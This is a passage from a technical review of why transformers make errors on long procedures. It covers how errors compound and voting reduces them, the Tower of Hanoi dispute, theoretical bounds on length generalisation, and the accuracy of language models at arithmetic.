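Rounding also makes larger errors permanent. If a wrong digit gets the highest score, the text then contains that digit and no record of how close the choice was.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace many mistakes to this threshold. At each step of an addition, a model needs to attend to only two digits and a carry, and should ignore the rest of the text. In their account, small errors in this attention add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error is large enough. From some simplifying assumptions, they derive a formula for accuracy on a task of length c. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the answer can go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes

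accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If every step instead had the same independent chance of error, and accuracy at length 100 were still 63%, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. On the threshold account, a model can therefore look almost perfect on short tasks and then fail abruptly on longer ones, even though it works the same way throughout.

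Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They measured the models' answers but not their attention, so other causes might produce similar curves.

### How errors compound and how voting reduces them

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. A model that is 99.9% accurate per step completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

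The same formula also means that a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its accuracy on each step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete ten times as many steps.

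Voting on each step helps even more, if errors are independent. The table starts from an accuracy of 99.9% per vote.

| Votes per step | Error per step | 1,000 steps all right | 1 million steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

An ordinary program can count the votes, so the counting adds practically no errors of its own, unlike von Neumann's majority parts.

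Voting works less well against errors that the voters share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models these errors as a state that occurs with some probability and changes the error rate of all voters at once. If every voter makes the same mistake on 1 step in 10,000, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 1 in 10,000, and a million steps will contain about 100 mistakes. Voting can even raise the error rate. If each voter is wrong 60% of the time on a particular step, a majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time.

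The imaginary adder that looks back only a few places is an extreme case. A thousand copies of it would all give the same wrong answer for a row of 9s plus 1, because they all follow the same faulty rule. Restoration and voting protect against errors caused by noise, but they can't correct a wrong rule.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a public argument in June 2025 about whether language models can follow long procedures. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31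 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small stacks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A fixed error rate per move doesn't explain this. If half of all attempts went wrong by move 40, a fixed rate would also make about 42% of attempts with five disks fail, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those almost perfectly. The models failed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have limits in exact computation.

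Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the length of the required output. Some models had cut their lists of moves short and written that this was to avoid making them too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. But a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks at about 10 tokens a move, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed well before that.

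In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistakes came too early for the output limit to have caused them. They also ruled out random sampling of tokens as the cause by making DeepSeek-R1 take the highest-scoring token every time. The model then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18% of the puzzles with random sampling.

Lawsen was right that some of the larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it solved one with 100 pairs of people. They also had it solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long outputs, but it still struggled at around eight disks.

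Both sides were therefore partly right. A model that writes a correct program for 15 disks can state the rule exactly but may still fail to carry it out move by move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound until the model loses track of the position.

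### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common words numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

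The models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Earlier errors made the model's later steps less reliable, unlike in a digital circuit, where a wrong bit can spoil later results but doesn't make the later gates more likely to fail.

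Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in those records. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also tends to continue a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Without it, none of the tested models could reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a fairly easy test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

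Studies from 2026 still find that accuracy falls as procedures get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on arithmetic procedures of 95 steps than on those of five, and models rarely corrected a wrong first answer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains, though it fell much less when the model used the coding tool Codex. This benchmark tests execution less directly than keeping a running total does, since the model also has to design the scene.

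Keeping an explicit record can help, but the record can also become inaccurate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model writes down and reads back at every step stays accurate when uninterrupted. Inserting blocks of other text harmed the counter far more than it harmed the model's work on individual items. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried an exact state through 196 dependent steps to compute an MD5 checksum, a digital fingerprint that a single wrong bit would make incorrect. Repeating the elementary operations and comparing the results made the arithmetic reliable.

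### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of redundancy to a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and each call handled a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. Because no call included the full history, a long record of mistakes could not build up in the prompt.

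For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If each vote is right with probability p and the required lead is k, the right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three votes, the error rate per move is about one in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. With a lead of two, that chance would be only about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

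The system solved the puzzle without an error, but the votes were not fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Voting after every move was important. Majority voting brought only marginal gains when Sinha and colleagues applied it to answers that each covered many steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes, because long sequences of moves are seldom entirely right. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the million-step system as using redundancy to shrink errors to near zero, much as von Neumann's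 restoring parts do.

The remaining probability of error is a weak objection, because computer chips can also make errors when a stray particle flips a bit, and people still rely on them for exact calculations. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the puzzle having no step that was consistently too hard for the model.

### Steps on which the votes agree and are wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers must swap places along a line. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again explained the strategy, and each call handled one move, with voting until one answer led by three votes. GPT-5.2 solved every run with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16.

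Length can't explain that result. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer more than half the time on a few particular moves, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so the moves are not hard in themselves, and a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors.

Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before. If a wrong move led to trouble later in the sequence, the model had a chance to correct it. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every run that had 15 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17. But if all the initial votes agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

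People supplied most of the restoration in these systems. Designers made language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, and Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves, wrote the strategy into the prompt and added the voting. Training supplied the accuracy on single moves and, in reasoning models, much of the ability to keep track of a long calculation in writing. Restoration can keep a continuous system on discrete steps, so the open question is how much of it networks can learn in training and how much people have to build in.

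## Whether a transformer that is right on short inputs has learned the rule for all lengths

One way to test how much of a procedure a network has learned is to give it inputs longer than any in its training. The rules for adding numbers, matching brackets and sorting lists cover inputs of every length, but every training set has a longest example. A network that has learned only a finite table, like the one for addition modulo 113, cannot handle inputs outside it. Shortcuts like the imaginary adder's usually fail on longer inputs too, because the cases they get wrong become more common.

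Testing a transformer on longer inputs can show that it hasn't learned the rule for all lengths, but cannot prove that it has. A network that works at three times the training length may still fail at ten times, and nobody can test every length. Theorists have therefore tried to work out which rules a transformer can learn from short inputs and apply to long ones, and how long the training examples need to be.

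### Programs that count

Much of this theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. The name is short for "counting RASP", and RASP is an earlier language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021. A C-RASP program reads a string of symbols. At each position it can check the symbol there, count the positions so far that meet some condition, and compare sums of such counts. It can combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", and its answer is the result at the last position. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a program needs only the comparison #a > #b, where # means "number so far".

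Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a longer program that accepts strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0. For the string (()()), the differences are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

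| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| Opening so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The program accepts this string. It rejects `())(`, which also has equal numbers of both brackets, because the difference falls to −1 at the third position.

Checking a condition "at every position" is also a form of counting, since the program can count the positions that fail and require the total to be 0. The bracket program therefore has counts inside a count, so its depth is two, and a transformer needs one layer for each level. A layer that attends evenly to the text so far computes an average, such as the share of positions that hold an opening bracket. Comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing two counts.

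### Which rules carry over

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that an idealised learner generalises any rule with a C-RASP program to longer inputs. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among these, it chooses one that is close to the simplest, in terms of features such as the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. From some n onwards, the chosen transformer is also right on every input of up to n symbols. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one fails at some length. Sufficiently long examples therefore rule out all the wrong ones, though the theorem gives no bound on the length needed.

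Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They chose the training settings partly by results on lengths up to 100, which makes success more likely. One set of tasks was 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 but still failed on the other four.

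One of the four matches the rule for carrying in addition. Its strings consist of the letters a, b and e, and the last letter other than e must be a b. Suppose someone reads a sum from right to left and writes b for a place whose digits add up to 10 or more, a for 8 or less, and e for exactly 9. A carry leaves the leftmost place exactly when the last letter other than e is a b. No C-RASP program computes this rule for strings of every length. The imaginary adder's shortcut does have a program, because the version of C-RASP that Huang and colleagues use can also refer to positions a fixed distance back.

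They proved that no C-RASP program can add n-digit numbers or copy arbitrary strings, because a program with a fixed number of counts can pass only a little information from the first half of a string to the second. Five counts, each between 0 and 100, have about 10¹⁰ possible combinations, while 100 binary digits can form about 10³⁰ strings, so the counts can't distinguish all the strings that might need copying. In the experiments, transformers copied longer strings well if no symbol occurred twice, and badly if symbols repeated. Without repeats, a network can find its place by looking for the symbol it has just written.

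### Why parity is hard

Parity, the rule for telling whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, also has no C-RASP program. A program with one bit of memory can compute parity for strings of any length. Transformers can represent the rule too, but they have repeatedly failed to learn a version that works on strings longer than those they were trained on.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped on its own. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so for parity a string of length n has sensitivity n. For "are most of the bits 1?", the average sensitivity grows only as the square root of n, and for "what is the first bit?" the sensitivity is always 1.

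Suppose a transformer averages over 1,000 bits. Flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.001, but for parity it must reverse the network's answer. The network can amplify the change with large weights or with layer normalisation, a standard step that divides the values inside the network by their spread. When the spread is tiny, this step magnifies small differences, but it also magnifies the effects of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will usually ruin its answers. Length generalisation would then require training to find exactly the right weights, whereas a digital circuit tolerates small errors.

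They also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much a small random change to the weights altered the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with input length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When the network wrote down the running parity after each bit, the effect stayed small for parity too, even at around 300 bits, because each step then depends on only two bits. The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs and does not describe how training proceeds.

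### When a rule has a program but training still fails

Parity becomes definable in C-RASP if the number of 1s has an upper limit. If the limit is 50, for example, a program can check whether the number is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. Huang and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that the idealised learner will eventually succeed, but transformers still fail in experiments.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the size of the program. Limited parity needs a separate case for every even number up to the limit k, so its program grows in proportion to k. The rule "more than k 1s" needs only one comparison, and writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. They proved that, for the programs they studied, a number of examples exponential in program size is enough, whereas the best earlier bound was doubly exponential.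 The new bound is exponential in k for limited parity but only polynomial in k for "more than k 1s". In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on "more than k 1s" and failed on limited parity at moderate values of k.

An upper bound doesn't prove that training needs so many examples, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. But program size is a better guide than definability alone, because any rule becomes definable once its inputs have a maximum length. A program can then list every case.

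### No formula for a safe training length

Suppose a rule can be written as a C-RASP program of at most c symbols. There are finitely many such programs, and any two that express different rules give different answers on some string. So there is a length L(c) such that a learner that saw the right answer for every string up to that length could identify the rule. Knowing L(c) would tell a developer how long the training examples need to be, but Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute L(c), or any upper limit on it, from c. This is true even for programs of depth two and the two-layer transformers that match them.

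Their proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution.

They first break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The value of each variable is the number of times its letter occurs. Checking an addition takes one comparison, #x + #y = #z. Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The string therefore has to lay out the multiplication as repeated blocks. For 3 × 2 = 6, with capitals as extra letters, it is

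xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

The spaces are only for readability. At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, which is 3. At every Y, it checks that there are equally many z's and Z's so far. Each block of z's must therefore be as long as the block of x's. The two y's mean there are two blocks, so the string has 3 × 2 = 6 z's. Finally, the program joins the strings for all the small equations with separators and requires each variable to have the same count wherever it occurs.

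If somebody could compute a safe length, a computer could decide whether any given equation has a solution. It would build the program for that equation and run it on every string up to that length. If the program accepted none of them, it would reject all longer strings too, and the equation would have no solution.

A short program can reject every string up to a very great length and still accept some longer ones. One example is a program that accepts only strings encoding a solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y greater than 0. The smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049. The string needs a symbol for every unit of x², so the program accepts nothing shorter than about 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. A learner that saw only shorter strings would have no reason to think the right answer is ever "yes".

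### Limited precision makes the length finite but large

The result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside their attention. Transformers that also round there can only count up to some limit. Yang and colleagues proved that for these fixed-precision transformers, a training length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and that some rules require a length that great. For example, the rule "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes about 20 binary digits to write, but the only string of a's that satisfies it has a million symbols.

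In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (October 2026) study the same fixed-precision networks and also ask how many examples these networks need. They first prove that if two of these networks agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. As such a network reads, it adds information to its memory and never removes any. A machine that compares two of them therefore moves through a chain of states without ever going back. The chain's length is at most C, so if the two networks disagree on any string, they also disagree on one with at most C symbols.

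Random examples of length C are a very inefficient way to find such a string. In the worst case, each symbol has a 1/s chance of moving the machine forward, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With s = 2 and C = 20, about one random string in a million reaches the end of the chain within 20 symbols, but 56% reach it within 40. Doubling the length of the examples can thus reduce the number needed by a factor of more than 500,000. Making them longer still brings little further benefit.

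Henry and colleagues tested this on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred. They evaluated the networks on strings five times as long as those in training, and kept only runs that got every training example right. The networks needed longer examples, and more of them, to learn more complicated rules. Lengthening the examples often reduced the total amount of training text needed by far more than adding new examples did.

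These bounds don't contradict the uncomputability result, because they apply to fixed-precision networks, which are weaker than the networks in that result. Fixed-precision networks can't decide at every length whether a's outnumber b's, because they can't keep an exact count once the strings are long enough. Real computers have fixed precision, so some finite training length is enough for any real model. But the formulas for C depend on how many different values the network's numbers can take, and Henry and colleagues say the constants are too large to give realistic figures. With random examples, they guarantee only a low error rate on longer random strings, which is statistical learning by the definitions used here. Only the theorem about complete agreement up to length C concerns exactness.

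### Worst cases and ordinary rules

Yang and colleagues' bounds have to hold for the hardest rule in a whole class, including rules for recognising solutions of Diophantine equations, which nobody trains a language model to do. For any single rule, a finite training length is enough, and for simple rules it can be short. Yang and colleagues report that Thomas Chen and colleagues had earlier found that, for one-layer programs such as majority, strings up to a length quadratic in the program's largest constant suffice.

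The theorem also concerns a learner that must know when it has seen enough. A learner that tries short programs first may find the right rule much sooner, without being able to tell that it has.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their result is one reason why transformers in practice generalise only to somewhat longer inputs, for instance from length 50 to 150. This seems doubtful for the usual test tasks, because their rules have short programs and already differ from similar rules on short strings. For these tasks, the training method and the training examples are more likely causes. Experiments on automata and sorting give more direct evidence about both.

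### Counting instead of keeping track

An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. An automaton with two states can track the carry in addition, or parity. A recurrent network can imitate an automaton directly because it reads one symbol at a time and applies the same weights at every step. A transformer has far fewer layers than a long string has symbols, so it needs a more parallel method.

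Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a parallel method always exists. A network can work out what each pair of neighbouring symbols does to the state, then each group of four, then eight, and so on. For 100 symbols this takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" more broadly than it is used here, for any such shallow method, even one that is correct on all strings of the given length.

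They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of its answers right on new strings. The networks could not simply have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million strings in training, and with two symbols there are about 10³⁰ possible strings of that length.

The parity network did much worse when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% it had trained on, and when the strings became longer. Liu and colleagues suspected that it was counting the 1s and then looking up whether the total was even. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so other totals rarely appear in training. The network was indeed less accurate on totals that were rare in training. A recurrent network trained on the same task stayed perfect, since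 it only had to keep updating one bit. Transformers also stayed perfect when Liu and colleagues had them write down each state and biased them towards looking at recent positions.

### Two ways to sort a list

A parity network that counts fails because of how it represents the problem. In sorting, the same architecture trained on the same data can learn either a method that works on longer lists or one that doesn't. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained many copies of a small transformer that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and no information about the position of a symbol in the list. It was given 16 different whole numbers, typically between 1 and 256, and had to write them out in order.

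Gatmiry and colleagues analysed networks that had all learned to sort random lists of length 16 perfectly. When they removed the second layer's attention, the networks that had learned a single-stage method still sorted every list, while those that had learned a two-stage method failed on practically all of them. On longer lists, with the attention left in place, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect and the single-stage networks failed.

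The difference comes from numbers that are close together. When a list contains 16 of the numbers from 1 to 256, neighbouring values are about 15 apart on average. With 128 numbers the average gap is about 2, and a list of all 256 has only gaps of 1. The single-stage networks cannot handle lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones, so the fault is already present at the training length. Random tests at that length would never reveal it, because fewer than one in 10²² random lists of 16 consists entirely of consecutive numbers. Training used about 246 million lists. It continued long after the networks had become perfect on random lists, but unlike in grokking, the extra training did not replace the faulty method.

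To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. In the single-stage networks, attention at the training length falls on about 3.6 numbers, and later parts of the network have to choose among them. At eight times the training length, it falls on about 8.7 numbers, compared with 3.1 for the first layer of the two-stage networks. That first layer deals mainly with small gaps between numbers, and the second layer with larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also found signs that the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search.

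Very small differences in the starting weights determined which method a network learned. In one set of 100 runs, with both layers starting at a scale of 0.010, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that to 100%, while raising only the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. Gatmiry and colleagues think a layer with larger starting weights learns sooner, so a first layer that starts with larger weights can solve the task before the second becomes useful.

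The single-stage networks did better than the two-stage networks at finding the smallest number in longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many values were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. A preference for the simpler method would therefore have helped with this task and harmed sorting. The researchers didn't test unlimited length on either task. A sorted list of different numbers from 1 to 256 has at most 256 entries, so the sorting results show only that the two-stage networks can handle a large but finite problem.

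### Written steps that carry over

A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With written steps it can in principle imitate any Turing machine, and hence run any algorithm. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked whether it can also learn steps that carry over to longer problems. Using C-RASP and an idealised learner like Huang and colleagues', they proved that if the written steps use a fixed set of tokens, the guarantee of length generalisation extends only to problems in TC⁰. It therefore doesn't cover the many problems outside TC⁰ that written steps make solvable.

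Two operations make it hard for a transformer to imitate a Turing machine, and both are difficult for C-RASP. A Turing machine keeps its data in a row of cells, so the transformer has to find the right cell among many that look alike. It must then find the most recent value written there, which is much like finding the most recent letter other than e.

Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving each cell its own label, called a signpost token. For the second, they record both the old and new values each time a cell changes. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record contains the changes 0 → 1, 1 → 0 and 0 → 1. The value has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The network can work this out by comparing the two counts, without identifying which change came last. Longer problems need more cells, so the supply of labels has to be unlimited. Kraus and colleagues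 proved that, with an unlimited supply, an idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer computations. The number of written tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

Parity doesn't need labels, but the format still matters. In the format that works on longer inputs, the network alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words and ends on "odd". At each step it only has to compare counts, whereas to keep a bit-by-bit record it would have to find the matching place in the input each time.

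Kraus and colleagues tested these formats on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols. On parity, the new format worked up to length 60, while the ordinary one failed. On a task that tracks five objects through a series of rearrangements, labels alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Labels also helped with evaluating logical formulas. These figures come from the best three runs, which the team selected partly by their results on longer inputs, so they show that training can find such a solution, but not how reliably it does.

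Three existing language models, the largest of them Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, generally did better on problems of 10 to 30 symbols when Kraus and colleagues asked them to use numbers as labels, especially on the longer problems. The need for unlimited labels is less of an obstacle in practice, because a real model can read only a limited amount of text and needs only enough labels for that. A harder problem is choosing a format for tasks that do not resemble the steps of a Turing machine.

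### Does scale help?

Larger language models reliably predict text better, but Yang and colleagues say that this pattern does not hold for length generalisation. They cite 2021 experiments in which models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, even when the parameter count rose 60-fold, from 50 million to 3 billion. More data beyond a certain amount also made little difference. Longer training examples did help, since models trained on 30-digit sums could add 60-digit numbers.

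The newer studies had similar results. Henry and colleagues found that the size of the trained network had relatively little effect on the number and length of examples it needed. In the sorting experiments, wider networks were less likely to learn the two-stage method. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32 values per symbol learned it, and none with 80 did. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that wider networks can tell close numbers apart more easily, so they need the second layer less.

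These results support the narrower claim that enlarging a network does little for length generalisation when the training examples stay the same. They come from small networks trained on a single task, and the uncomputability theorem adds little support because it concerns the length of the examples, not the size of the network. Developers of language models usually increase the amount of data along with the size of the model. More text contains longer sums and more worked solutions, and a large model may also learn to write its steps in a format that works for longer sums. If a new model can add longer numbers than its predecessor, any of these changes may be the reason, and outsiders can rarely tell which because they don't know how long the sums in its training data were.

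## How accurately large language models do arithmetic, and how they do it

Arithmetic tests more directly whether models turn a fuzzy skill into a firm rule as they grow. Every sum has one right answer, and a computer can generate and mark as many sums as a researcher wants. The results depend heavily on whether the model must give the answer at once (an answer-only test), can write out the steps first, or can write code that does the calculation.

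Adding numbers without written steps is awkward for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the model has to take the last digits into account before it writes anything. With written steps, it can start at the right and carry, as people learn to do at school.

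### The largest range without an error

Average accuracy doesn't show where a model's errors begin. Sato (2026) measured this in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* using the zero-error horizon, the largest n for which a model gets every problem up to size n right. The size of a multiplication problem is the larger of its two numbers, so a horizon of 20 means that the model gets all 400 products from 1 × 1 to 20 × 20 right and at least one problem of size 21 wrong. The prompt is fixed and asks for only the integer, and the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so its worst-case loss up to the horizon is 0, at least for that prompt.

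In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 had a multiplication horizon of 126 in this answer-only condition. The model got 15,876 products right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Its horizon for parity was only 4, because it labeled 11000 as having an odd number of 1s. Its horizon for balanced brackets was 10, because it labeled a string of 11 brackets as balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never balance.

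Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, again without written steps or tools. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100.

| Parameters (billions) | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Errors off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 75.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 79.3% | 76% |
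| 7 | 22 | 93.2% | 84% |
| 14 | 26 | 97.1% | 87% |
| 32 | 33 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 72 | 42 | 98.6% | 90% |

The horizon grows slowly with model size. The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only about twice its horizon. Accuracy predicts the horizon poorly, since the two largest models are equally accurate but make their first errors at different problem sizes. A single error can lower the horizon a lot, which makes it sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across five wordings, the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43.

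### Signs of a partly learned procedure

Sato thinks the smaller Qwen2.5 models mostly remember products, while the larger ones increasingly calculate them. The smallest model was more likely to be right about products that occur often in a large collection of web text, with a correlation of 0.27. In the two largest models, the correlation was only about 0.04.

Carries can also help distinguish lookup from calculation. Sato counts a product as having a carry if some digit of one number times some digit of the other is 10 or more. By this definition, 34 × 29 has a carry and 42 × 21 does not. A model that looks up products should be about as accurate on both, unless its training text contained one more often. A model that multiplies digit by digit needs extra steps for 34 × 29, and each can go wrong. Carries reduced accuracy more in the larger models, relative to how well those models did otherwise.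 The 32-billion model made its first error on 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986. It got the last digit right and was off by 20, as a person might be after mishandling a carry.

The larger models' errors are also far from random. The 72-billion-parameter model got 141 of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 wrong, and every one of those had at least one factor above 42. If errors had been equally likely for every product, the chance of this would be below one in a million.

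This is good evidence that the larger models do more than recall a table, but weaker evidence that they do long multiplication. Multiplications with carries tend to involve larger digits and so have larger answers, and Sato's statistical model didn't separate the effect of carrying from the effect of size. A language model that estimated the size of the answer and worked out its last digit separately would also make errors of 10, 20 or 30. If the larger models have learned a procedure, they have learned it only partly, since they still fail on two-digit numbers.

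### Adding longer numbers

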